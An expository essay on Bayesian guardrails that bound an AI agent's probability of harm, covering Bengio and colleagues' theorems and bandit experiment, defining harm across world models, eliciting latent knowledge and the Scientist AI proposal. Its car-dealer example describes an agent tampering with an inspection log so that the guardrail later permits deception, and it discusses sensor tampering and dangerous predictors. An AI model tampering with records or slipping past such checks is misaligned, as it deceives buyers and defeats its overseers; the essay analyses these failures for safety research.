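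The running total never exceeds 1, so every model with a weight of at least $\alpha$ passes the test. If the designers choose $\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model's weight always stays above $\alpha$ and the true model never leaves the set. In that case, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least as high as the correct one for every action at every step. The bound can fail only if the true model's weight falls too low, and proposing an action doesn't change that weight until the agent acts and observes the result. So a guardrail that computes the maximum exactly can check a million candidate actions without weakening the guarantee. An agent can benefit from trying many wordings of a message only if the guardrail's estimates contain errors.

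Cohen and Hutter build a plausible set by adding models until their total weight exceeds $\beta$. This gives the true model the same protection as Bengio and colleagues' α set if $1-\beta = \alpha$, but it can admit far more models. Suppose one model has half the weight and 100,000 others share the rest equally, with 0.000005 each. At $\beta = 0.99995$, Cohen and Hutter's set needs nearly all of the 100,000 to pass that threshold. At $\alpha = 0.00005$, the α set contains only the top model, because each of the others has too small a share of the running total. Many models with negligible individual weights therefore can't block actions under Bengio and colleagues' rule, though any of them could under Cohen and Hutter's.

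### One chance in a thousand

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance that the bound ever fails. They must then set $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$, so any model with a weight of one in 20,000 can block an action on its own.

Such a set can be large. Bengio and colleagues prove that a set of $n$ models must have a total weight of at least

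$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{n-1} w(\nu_1 \mid h_t)$$

and the total can't exceed 1. If the top model has a weight of 0.5, this caps the set at about 13,900 models. The cap is loose, because it allows for weights that grow down the list. When they have to shrink, the most that can fit is about 10,000, with each of them holding 0.00005 of the remaining half. Evidence makes the set smaller. Once the top model has a weight of 0.99, at most about 200 others can qualify.

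But the designers don't know the true model's prior weight. For a given $\alpha$, the guarantee only limits the probability that the bound ever fails to about $\alpha / w(\mu)$. If they set $\alpha$ just below 0.00005 and the true model's prior is really 0.0001, that limit is about one half. If the prior is 0.00001, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Designers face the same difficulty when they choose Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$.

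There is also a weaker bound that doesn't need the α set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every step and action,

$$P_\mu(H=1 \mid h_t, a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\delta\, w(\mu)}\; \sup_{\nu}\; w(\nu \mid h_t)\, P_\nu(H=1 \mid h_t, a)$$

This holds because the true model is one of those on the right-hand side, and its weight is at least $\delta\, w(\mu)$. The bound uses the same product as the rule for independent data, but multiplies it by $1/(\delta\, w(\mu))$, which is 20,000 here. The largest product for the dealer's message was 0.060, so the bound on the probability of harm is 1,200, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To bring the bound below 0.1, every product would have to be under 0.000005. A model with half the weight would then have to put the probability of harm below one in 100,000, even though the designers accept one in ten.

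Bengio originally suggested rejecting an action if this product exceeded a threshold for any hypothesis. The theorem shows how low that threshold would have to be. At 0.1, the guardrail would let the dealer's message through, since 0.060 is below it. The α set uses a model's weight only to decide whether to include the model, and doesn't multiply the model's estimate of harm by that weight. Bengio and colleagues consider it the safer or more useful rule, but they note that approximating the α set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

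Even when the bound on each action is correct, risk adds up over many actions. If the guardrail's threshold is $\theta$, the probability of harm over $n$ actions is at most $\delta + n\theta$, because the true model drops out of the set with probability at most $\delta$, and otherwise each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\theta$. With a $\delta$ of 0.05, a threshold of 0.002 keeps the total risk over 25 actions at or below 10 per cent. Keeping the same limit over 1,000 actions would require a threshold of 0.00005.

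### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. Theirs has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. The features are set at random for each episode, and the agent can see them. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which also changes each episode, determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has switched on, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. For example, if an arm has features 1, 4, 7 and 9 switched on, and features 4, 7 and 8 add to the reward, the arm's average reward is 2.

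The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them exactly after each reward. It picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. If two arms' expected rewards differ by two points, it is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the arm with the higher expectation.

Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The limit is about 4.1, an estimate of the average reward one can expect from the best of the ten arms. An arm that pays 4 on average explodes almost half the time, one that pays 3 about 13 per cent of the time, and one that pays 2 less than 2 per cent of the time. In the 2024 preprint, the limit was the average reward of the best arm in that particular episode,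 so the most dangerous arm always had a harm probability of 0.5. In the 2025 published version, the limit no longer depends on the hidden list, and an episode may contain several very dangerous arms or none.

Each episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before every step, a guardrail removes any arm whose estimated harm is above its threshold, and if it removes them all, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, for various thresholds up to 0.1 and various values of $\alpha$. One of the four is given the hidden list, to provide a standard of comparison.

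| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true probability | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all hidden lists, by weight | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| α set, α near 0 | The highest estimate in a large set | Few deaths and little reward, even at higher thresholds |
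| α set, α near 1 | The highest estimate in a very small set | Few blocked actions and frequent deaths |
| Largest product | The estimate of the cautious model | About as cautious as the α set with α near 0 |

Many deaths occur under the cheating guardrail at a threshold of 0.1 because it allows risks just under 0.1, and taking such a risk 25 times will very likely end in an explosion. Uncertainty doesn't contribute to these deaths, since the guardrail uses the true risk of every arm.

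For the α set, raising $\alpha$ at first earned more reward, because the agent could use arms with higher rewards. At a threshold of 0.1, this trend began to reverse for high values of $\alpha$, as agents died too early to collect much. With middling values, the α set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The worst-case rule therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this experiment. But the experiment is unusually favorable to averaging. The main reason to use a worst-case rule is that the agent's weights might be poorly calibrated, and here they are perfectly calibrated because the hidden lists are drawn from the agent's prior.

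### Why a small α blocked nearly everything

The experiment is close to the worked case above. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so limiting the chance of failure to 5 per cent requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Any $\alpha$ above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, gives no guarantee at all.

Before the first reward, all 1,024 lists have equal weight, so the α set contains every list for any $\alpha$ small enough to give a guarantee. One of these is the list of ten ones, under which every feature that is on adds 1 to the average reward. No other list predicts a higher reward for any arm, and so none predicts more harm. The guardrail therefore uses the list of ones to calculate every arm's harm probability. For an arm with four features on, that list gives an average reward of 4 and a harm probability of about 0.45. The posterior average of the harm probability is only 0.07, because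 under most lists some of the four features add nothing to the reward.

With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail with such a small $\alpha$ allows only arms with two features or fewer, which is about one arm in 18. By this calculation, the guardrail blocks all ten arms before the first step in more than half of the episodes, and with a threshold of 0.01 it does so in about 90 per cent of them. An episode that ends before the agent acts counts as one without a death, so the death rate for a small $\alpha$ is low partly because the agent often never acts. An agent that never acts also never collects the evidence that would shrink the set.

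The guardrail that uses the largest product behaves much the same way for the same reason. When all the weights are equal, the largest product belongs to whichever list predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues included this guardrail even though the experiment's data break its theorem's assumptions. The agent's choices change as it learns, so the observations do not all come from one distribution. Two different hidden lists can also make identical predictions if they differ only in a feature that none of the ten arms has.

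### Wrong about the dangerous arms

A larger $\alpha$ avoids the paralysis but creates a worse problem. In a separate test, an agent chose among the arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions, while Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the highest estimate in the α set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which falls to zero when $\alpha$ is about 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the actual rate was still well above zero, so the rule seemed to work far outside the range the theorem covers.

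For large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, and the good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms.

This is probably because a large $\alpha$ leaves very few models in the set. At the start of an episode, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 keeps just ten of the 1,024 lists, and the choice of those ten is arbitrary because all the lists have equal weight. The true list is among them about 1 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for a safe arm, because most lists predict at least as much reward as the arm actually gives. But an arm is dangerous because unusually many of its features give reward, and few lists predict that. For example, an arm with six features has an average reward of 4 or more on only about a third of the lists, so a guardrail that uses one or two lists will often miss the danger.

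How often the bound is correct is therefore a misleading measure of such a guardrail, because the bound could hold for 95 actions in 100 and fail on the five dangerous ones. By contrast, while the true model is in the set, the theorem's bound holds for dangerous and harmless actions alike. But that protection requires an $\alpha$ below $w(\mu)$, and in this experiment an $\alpha$ that low made the guardrail block almost every action.

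### From exact weights to a neural network

The agent in the experiment could calculate its posterior exactly, so these failures came from the rule itself, not from calculation errors. Even with a perfect estimator, a designer would have to choose between a small $\alpha$ that stops the agent and a large one that fails to block the most dangerous actions, at least until the evidence had concentrated the weights.

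The experiment can't show that a real system could follow the rule, because its setup left out the main difficulties. The true model was one of 1,024, and the experimenters knew its prior weight. In every model, harm meant a reward above a known limit, and the agent saw every reward. The agent did not try to get round the guardrail. When one of the co-authors introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, he called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments". He expected readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, which supplies the weights and the harm estimates, and he agreed. He saw the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof that a system is safe.

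In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes training neural networks to estimate the weights. He points out that such estimates can converge to the exact posterior with more computing power but no more data, so safety might improve as AI systems become more powerful. A guardrail could then get closer to the ideal that the theorems describe. But more computing power would not raise the true model's prior weight or shrink the α set, and the experiment shows how restrictive the ideal can be even when it is computed exactly.

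A trained network might also help to find the most cautious model. Bengio suggests sampling models on the assumption that the action will cause harm, which makes the chance of drawing a model proportional to its weight times its harm probability. Ordinary sampling draws models in proportion to their weights alone. In the dealer's case, ordinary sampling draws the trusting-buyer model one time in ten, and Bengio's method draws it five times in six. Rare models are harder to find. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.00005 predicts harm with probability 0.9, and the others together contribute an average harm of 0.01. For a 95 per cent chance of finding that model, ordinary sampling would need about 60,000 draws and Bengio's method nearly 700. The guardrail would have to repeat this search for every action it checks.

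Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error in a learned posterior, and their seriousness depends on how they affect the α set. If the network includes a model that the evidence has ruled out, the guardrail may block some harmless actions, but the true model is still in the set. Small errors in the weights matter mainly for models close to the cut-off, and Bengio thinks designers could measure and allow for them. The most serious error is missing a plausible model altogether, because if that model is the true one, the guardrail's estimate is no longer guaranteed to bound the real risk.

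A missing model is also hard to detect. Sampling from the network won't reveal it, because the network assigns it almost no probability. Bengio proposes a second, more exploratory network to look for overlooked hypotheses, and wants the AI to consider every theory that people have already written down, such as in the scientific literature. The AI could then miss only theories that people had also missed. That might be enough for the car dealer's agent, since people have written about gullible buyers for centuries, but it is less reassuring about the consequences of an action that nobody has taken.

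## What does "harm" refer to in each world model?

The worst-case rule needs a value for the harm variable $H$ in every plausible world model, including the car dealer's model of clicks and payments. That model doesn't represent beliefs, so "deceive" has nothing to refer to in it. If $H$ is always 0 there, the model can never block a message, and if $H$ is always 1, it blocks every message for as long as it stays in the plausible set.

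Setting $H$ to 0 in a model without beliefs causes no problem while another plausible model includes them, because the prohibition uses the highest estimate. But models gain weight only by predicting the data. If the models with beliefs get some details of buyers' behaviour wrong and the clicks model doesn't, they lose weight and may all stop counting as plausible. The highest estimate of deception is then zero, so the prohibition allows the agent to mislead anyone.

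### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) made an early attempt to supply such definitions automatically. In one of his examples, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

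An agent can avoid this problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs, which stay the same whichever model it uses. Cohen and Hutter take this approach by defining events on histories. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

He suggests that a programmer assign utilities by hand in one model that people understand. A fixed procedure would then translate them into every other model before anyone switches the agent on. Doing the translation first suits a worst-case rule because the agent cannot choose a convenient definition of harm.

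His procedure covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The translation $\phi$ assigns every state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The same method could translate a harm variable.

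To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ from the old model to the new one and looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, it should match what the new model predicts directly. The observations should match too. The two maps minimise

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big)$$

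where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models and $D$ adds up the KL divergences of the matrices' columns.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search started from random maps and improved them in small steps, settling on several solutions. The best of ten runs matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

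That split matters more for a prohibition than for this goal. Suppose the agent must never stand on the second square from the left. In the five-square model, the second square is certainly a violation and the middle one is a violation with probability 0.503, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out both. If a different map assigned the middle square entirely to the old third square, the agent could stand there. The even split scores best at matching predictions, but that is no evidence of what the designer wanted to forbid.

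The procedure also compares states only by their behavior, not their labels. If two new states lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, swapping them leaves the score unchanged. For example, if a deceived buyer and an informed buyer click and pay alike, we could not tell from the score which of them the prohibition protects. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

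### Harm that happened and harm on record

Bengio and colleagues propose a method that needs data about harm instead of a written safety rule. They leave the process for producing that data to future work. Any such process keeps a record, which an agent may be able to corrupt.

Suppose an inspector phones each buyer after the conversation, finds out whether the buyer has a false belief about the car, and logs the answer. Every entry so far has been correct. In the *occurrence model*, $H = 1$ if the buyer was deceived. In the *record model*, $H = 1$ if the log records that the buyer was deceived. As long as the log is accurate, both models predict the same entries, so even ten thousand correct entries don't change the ratio between their weights. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the occurrence model to outweigh the record model, even if the recording is always correct.

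The worst-case rule can handle this because it doesn't need to pick one model. Suppose these are the only two models and the record model starts with ten times the weight of the other, giving 0.91 and 0.09. The α set then contains both models if $\alpha = 0.05$, but only the record model if $\alpha = 0.1$. If there are other models too, the weights will fluctuate, but an $\alpha$ below $\delta$ times the smaller of these two models' priors keeps both in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ for as long as the log works.

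While the record model and the occurrence model are both in the set, the agent can't deceive a buyer and then delete the entry. The probability of harm is near zero under the record model but still 0.6 under the occurrence model, and the higher estimate determines whether the plan is allowed.

The agent might instead tamper with the log before deceiving anyone, so that the log shows "not deceived" whatever the inspector enters. The record model then predicts no recorded harm, and the occurrence model predicts no harm because editing a log doesn't mislead a buyer. The guardrail will therefore permit the edit unless the occurrence model also counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues state this condition, and claim only that a system could then try to avoid a *first* instance of tampering.

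The first edit can be enough to remove the protection. Suppose that, after it, the agent sends only permitted messages, each with a 2 per cent chance of misleading the buyer. The occurrence model still treats the log as accurate, so it gives each "not deceived" entry a probability of 0.98. The record model accounts for the edit and gives each entry a probability of 1. After 32 such entries, the occurrence model's weight falls below 0.05 and it leaves the set. From then on, the guardrail will permit deception, even if the agent did not plan this.

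A more detailed model could represent the buyer's beliefs and the log separately, and predict that the edit would corrupt the log. If $H$ referred to the beliefs in that model, buyers would stay protected. But describing the beliefs, the log and the ways of corrupting the log takes a longer program than describing the log alone, so a prior that favours short programs would give the detailed model less weight than the record model. Both models would make the same predictions even after the tampering, so no observation could change their relative weights.

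### Facts the sensors don't show

This is close to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider central to aligning powerful machine-learning systems. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, because predicting the footage requires it, but the footage doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to report such facts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, where the aim is to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay there from predictions that it will only appear to.

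Developers could train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions about what the predictor represents, but they can reward it only for answers they can check. In those cases, a reporter that describes what a person watching the footage would conclude gives the same answers as one that describes what happened. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, just as the occurrence and record models diverge only when the log fails.

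The harm bounds assume that someone has already specified what "harm" refers to in each world model. One co-author agreed on the Alignment Forum that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The same co-author thought that the oracle's harm estimates would require solving ELK (eliciting latent knowledge), and that Bengio would probably agree.

The worst-case rule makes the problem easier in one respect. Because it acts on the most alarming answer, designers would only have to include the truthful reporter among the plausible ones, without knowing which one it was. But a set broad enough to include it will probably also include reporters that falsely report tampering. In the earlier example, evidence ruled out the trusting-buyer model once it made poor predictions. Reporters attached to the same predictor make no competing predictions about the data, so that kind of evidence would never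 rule out the ones that raise false alarms.

### One sale and two definitions of harm

Even a model that represents beliefs, money and the log correctly needs a definition of harm, and researchers disagree about that too. Bengio and colleagues mention two causal frameworks for quantifying harm, by Richens and colleagues (2022) and Beckers and colleagues (2023), but adopt neither. Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Beckers and colleagues start from a default level of welfare and ask whether the agent's choice caused the person to fall below it.

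Suppose a buyer will pay £2,000 too much for the car unless someone mentions the collision. The agent sends "It passed its inspection in March", and the buyer overpays. If the agent had sent nothing, the buyer would have overpaid by the same amount.

| What the definition compares the outcome with | Loss from the message | Loss from silence |
|---|---|---|
| The result of saying nothing, as the default action | £0 | £0 |
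| The result of disclosing the collision, as the default action | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| A fair price, as the default level of welfare | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The message does no harm if the default action is silence, but it does if the default level of welfare is set by a fair price, because the agent could have disclosed the collision and the buyer would then have paid less. Changing the default action to disclosure removes the disagreement in this case, so the verdict depends heavily on a default that someone has to choose. Taking the worst case over all three rows would rule out both the message and silence, leaving only disclosure.

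Defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened creates a further difficulty. Suppose half of all buyers overpay after the message and half overpay after silence. If the same people overpay either way, the message harms nobody, relative to silence. If the people who overpay after the message would have paid a fair price after silence, it harms half of all buyers. Each buyer receives either the message or silence, so no experiment can show which is true. Two world models could therefore predict the same results for every possible experiment, yet assign harm probabilities of 0 and 0.5.

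### Keeping several readings of the rule

A designer who can't settle on one definition could keep several and apply the strictest plausible one. Bengio and colleagues suggest getting these definitions from a system that learns to translate ordinary sentences into formal variables and assigns probabilities to the possible translations of an ambiguous sentence. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand.

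Evidence can change the weights of the interpretations only if it bears on what the designer meant. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two interpretations of "never deceive a buyer". The first forbids false sentences, and the second forbids creating false beliefs. If the dealer marks an outright lie as a violation, that verdict is equally likely under both interpretations, so the weights stay at 0.5, however many such lies the dealer marks. If the dealer marks a true but misleading message as a violation, and that verdict had a probability of 0.05 under the first interpretation and 0.95 under the second, the weights become 0.05 and 0.95.

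This works well for vague words, and the agent is safe from the start if the stricter reading is in the set. But it doesn't solve the problem of the log. A dealer can mark only the deceptions that are discovered, so the dealer's verdicts will never distinguish "never deceive a buyer" from "never deceive a buyer in a way the dealer would discover". Protection again depends on whether the first reading has enough prior weight to stay in the set.

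### Lava in the path

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), applies a worst case to what designers meant in situations they hadn't thought of. A designer writes a reward function while picturing a particular training environment. The agent treats that function as evidence about the reward the designer really wanted, and assumes only that it produces good behaviour in that environment:

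$$P(r \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M)\,P(r)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward function the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ is the training environment and $r$ is a candidate for the true reward. The likelihood $P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M)$ is high if an agent that followed $\tilde r$ in the training environment would do well under $r$.

In the paper's main example, the designer thinks of grass and dirt but forgets about lava, which doesn't appear in training. The agent would have behaved the same way in training whatever value lava had, so the posterior remains very uncertain about that value. When the agent later encounters lava, it plans for the worst reward function it considers plausible and goes around the lava.

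Suppose an agent scores 10 for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for each square of dirt it crosses. The long route crosses 16 squares of dirt, for a total of 8.4. The short route crosses seven squares of dirt and three of lava. If lava is equally likely to be worth −1, −0.1 or +1 per square, the short route totals 6.3, 9.0 or 12.3. An agent that maximizes its average score takes the short route, which averages 9.2, but an agent that maximizes its worst-case score takes the long route, because the short one could total only 6.3.

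A prohibition gives little guidance on cases its author never considered, and an agent should treat that gap as uncertainty, not as permission. But the agent has to recognise that the case is new. If its world model classes lava as reddish dirt, the designer's reward function appears to cover lava, and the agent has no uncertainty to be cautious about. An agent whose world model doesn't represent beliefs would miss a new form of deception for the same reason.

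Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a common scale. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome under one reward function doesn't change which behaviour scores highest under it, but it can change which function gives the lowest value. Probabilities of harm avoid this problem because they all run from 0 to 1.

### Statements with their sources attached

A more recent proposal tries to separate facts from records in the training data itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a safety argument for the predictor in the *Scientist AI*, a system that LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is developing. The predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. It could answer scientific questions or act as a guardrail for other agents.

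Most human text records what people have claimed. A predictor trained to continue such text may learn to repeat those claims and to imitate the aims of the people who made them. Before training, the developers would therefore convert every record into either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a *communication act*, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time. Most ordinary sources would become communication acts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The record that he wrote this is true even though his claim is false.

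At the dealership, a log entry would become "the inspector wrote on 3 May that the buyer was not deceived". The system's Explainer component proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever a source makes a claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true. The predictor must therefore assign a separate probability to "the buyer was not deceived", and a guardrail can use that probability instead of the probability of the log entry.

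A separate variable doesn't necessarily mean what its name suggests. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be central to the best explanations of what people say, because beliefs tend to have causes in the world and one fact can explain many people's statements. They also assume that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor will understand the statements that matter. The same words occur in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, so a variable with the wrong meaning should fit some of these and clash with others. Bengio and colleagues say developers should test both assumptions, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim.

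This argument is most convincing when there are many independent ways to learn about the same fact. A road accident leaves photographs, injuries and witnesses, but a buyer's false belief may leave only the inspector's entry. In that case, "deceived" and "logged as deceived" explain the data about that buyer equally well. Data from elsewhere might help, since people have written a lot about deception that nobody noticed at the time. But Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, and say that people can generally only infer their probability. They argue that the predictor can come close to the correct Bayesian posterior for statements about them, but that posterior may itself be wrong about the buyer.

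If the evidence leaves a word ambiguous, the predictor should spread its probability over the possible meanings. The guardrail then blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. The guardrail therefore averages over the meanings rather than using the worst case.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01 if the system withholds an answer. Releasing the answer leaves that probability unchanged under one reading of "harm" and raises it to 0.6 under another. If the second reading has a weight of 0.1, the average probability rises to 0.069 and the log-odds increase by about 2. If it has a weight of 0.001, the log-odds increase by only about 0.06. A guardrail that limits the increase in log-odds to 0.5 would block the answer at the first weight but release it at the second. A worst-case rule with a small enough $\alpha$ would block it at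 both weights.

### Many errors or one misreading

The main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors conspire to let a harmful event through. The designers choose the event, $H$. Bengio and colleagues call it a very difficult normative question whether they have chosen the right one, and don't try to answer it. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a fixed amount, compared with never answering any question. At every step $t$ of training,

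$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

where $\nu_t$ is the distribution of predictors that training might have produced by then. To define the other two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with about the same training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band.

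The proof takes a few lines because the inequality follows almost directly from these definitions. The more important part is the case for thinking that both numbers are small. A randomly initialised predictor is very unlikely to make exactly the mistakes that a complicated disaster requires. Training rewards predictors only for matching the posterior on a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses their answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. Because of it, training does not directly favour the dangerous predictors over others with the same error.

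Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first reason with a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm to 100 users, each of whose conversations has 100 critical turns. If the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns for the harm to occur, and misjudges each one with probability 0.01, the chance that it misjudges them all is $10^{-20000}$. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they say that the theorem doesn't need this assumption and that the figures are only illustrative.

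A misunderstanding of "harm" would produce highly correlated errors. A guardrail that took "the user was harmed" to mean "a clinician recorded harm" could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but they argue that it should conflict with paraphrases and other related statements, and that training doesn't particularly encourage it. This is the same argument that made the meaning of the variables plausible, so it is weakest in the same cases, where the record is the only evidence of harm.

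The definition of "dangerous" leaves a larger gap because it uses the ideal posterior's probability of $H$ rather than what actually happens. If that posterior gave the probability of recorded harm instead of harm itself, a predictor that copied it perfectly could pass as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that deploying the ideal posterior behind the guardrail would be safe over a series of answers, since many small permitted risks can add up.

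*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the work, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The paper gives no figure for that chance, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor in the bound can be computed directly in practice. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

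Bengio and colleagues say that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the predictor might represent facts internally that the Explainer can't express in words. They argue that their guarantee doesn't require a full solution, since a predictor that used such facts to cause harm would still have to make a coordinated pattern of errors. To test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare, they propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test couldn't prove it.

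## Which world models must be in the set?

Even if every world model defines harm correctly, the worst-case rule protects only against dangers that at least one model in the plausible set predicts. The harm bounds meet this condition by assuming that the process that generates the data is among the candidates and has a prior weight above zero (the true-model assumption). Nobody knows how to check this assumption for an agent acting in the open world. Adding more candidates makes it more likely to hold, but also has drawbacks.

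### When every model misses the same danger

Suppose the car dealer's agent has only three models of the buyer, as informed, hasty or trusting. It proposes a message that mentions the collision, the repair and the passed inspection. All three models put the probability of misleading the buyer at 0.001. But the actual buyer reads messages through a translation app that drops the sentence about the collision, so the true probability is 0.7. The highest estimate in the set is 0.001, so the guardrail lets the message through. A smaller α wouldn't help, because all three models are already in the set.

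More data may not help if the set lacks the true model. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data from a fixed source, the posterior then concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true model. Those candidates predict the data better than the others in the set, but they may still predict harm very poorly.

If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the weights never settle. Bengio and colleagues prove this with a coin example, and the same thing can happen at the dealership. Suppose one model predicts that each buyer asks a follow-up question with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, while the true figure is 0.5. With equal priors, the log of the ratio between their weights is a random walk that moves up or down by the same amount with each buyer. Once the number of buyers who asked and the number who didn't differ by four, the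 model with the lower weight is at about 0.03 and drops out of an α set with $\alpha = 0.05$. This takes 16 buyers on average. Later the walk reverses and the other model drops out, and this repeats forever. If only one of the two models predicts harm from some message, the guardrail will keep changing its decision on that message even though the buyers' behavior stays the same.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bounds, concludes that without the true model there is "no graceful degradation". *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is right about the theorems as Bengio and colleagues state them, but their method of proof does yield a weaker result for approximate models. Suppose a candidate $\nu$ gives every possible history at least $c$ times the probability that the true process $\mu$ gives it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

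$$w(\nu \mid h_t) \ge \delta\, c\, w(\nu) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Like the bound on the true model's weight, this follows from applying Ville's inequality to $\bar{P}(h_t)/P_\mu(h_t)$, the average prediction of all the candidates divided by the true probability. So the approximate model stays in the α set if $\alpha < \delta\, c\, w(\nu)$, and the bound holds if that model also never underestimates harm.

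Because $c$ covers the whole history, small errors multiply. Suppose 10 per cent of customers complain and the approximate model predicts 11 per cent. Its log-likelihood falls behind that of the true model by an average of about 0.0005 nats per customer, so its likelihood is typically lower by a factor of about 190 after 10,000 customers and about $10^{23}$ after 100,000. If a rival model has the complaint rate exactly right but doesn't recognise deception, the approximate model will eventually drop out of the set. An agent that is well protected in its first year could therefore be unprotected by its tenth.

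### A class wide enough to hold the truth

One answer, suggested by Cohen and Hutter, is to include all *semicomputable* world models, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. They say this class is large enough to make the assumption that it contains the true model "innocuous". The true model is in the class if the world follows any rules that a program could follow.

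The class needs to be countable so that every model in it can have positive prior weight. A designer might instead let the complaint rate be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The class then contains the true rate, but every exact number has zero prior weight, so the bounds don't apply. Bengio and colleagues cite results showing that, under further assumptions, the posterior still concentrates near the truth in such classes.

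One drawback of the universal class is that it can give the true model a tiny prior weight. Suppose that each extra bit of program halves a model's prior and that the true model takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Its prior weight is then about $10^{-301}$, and limiting the chance of failure to 5 per cent requires an α below $5 \times 10^{-303}$. At the start, the set would include every model whose program is at most four bits longer than the true one, including some that predict disaster whatever the agent does.

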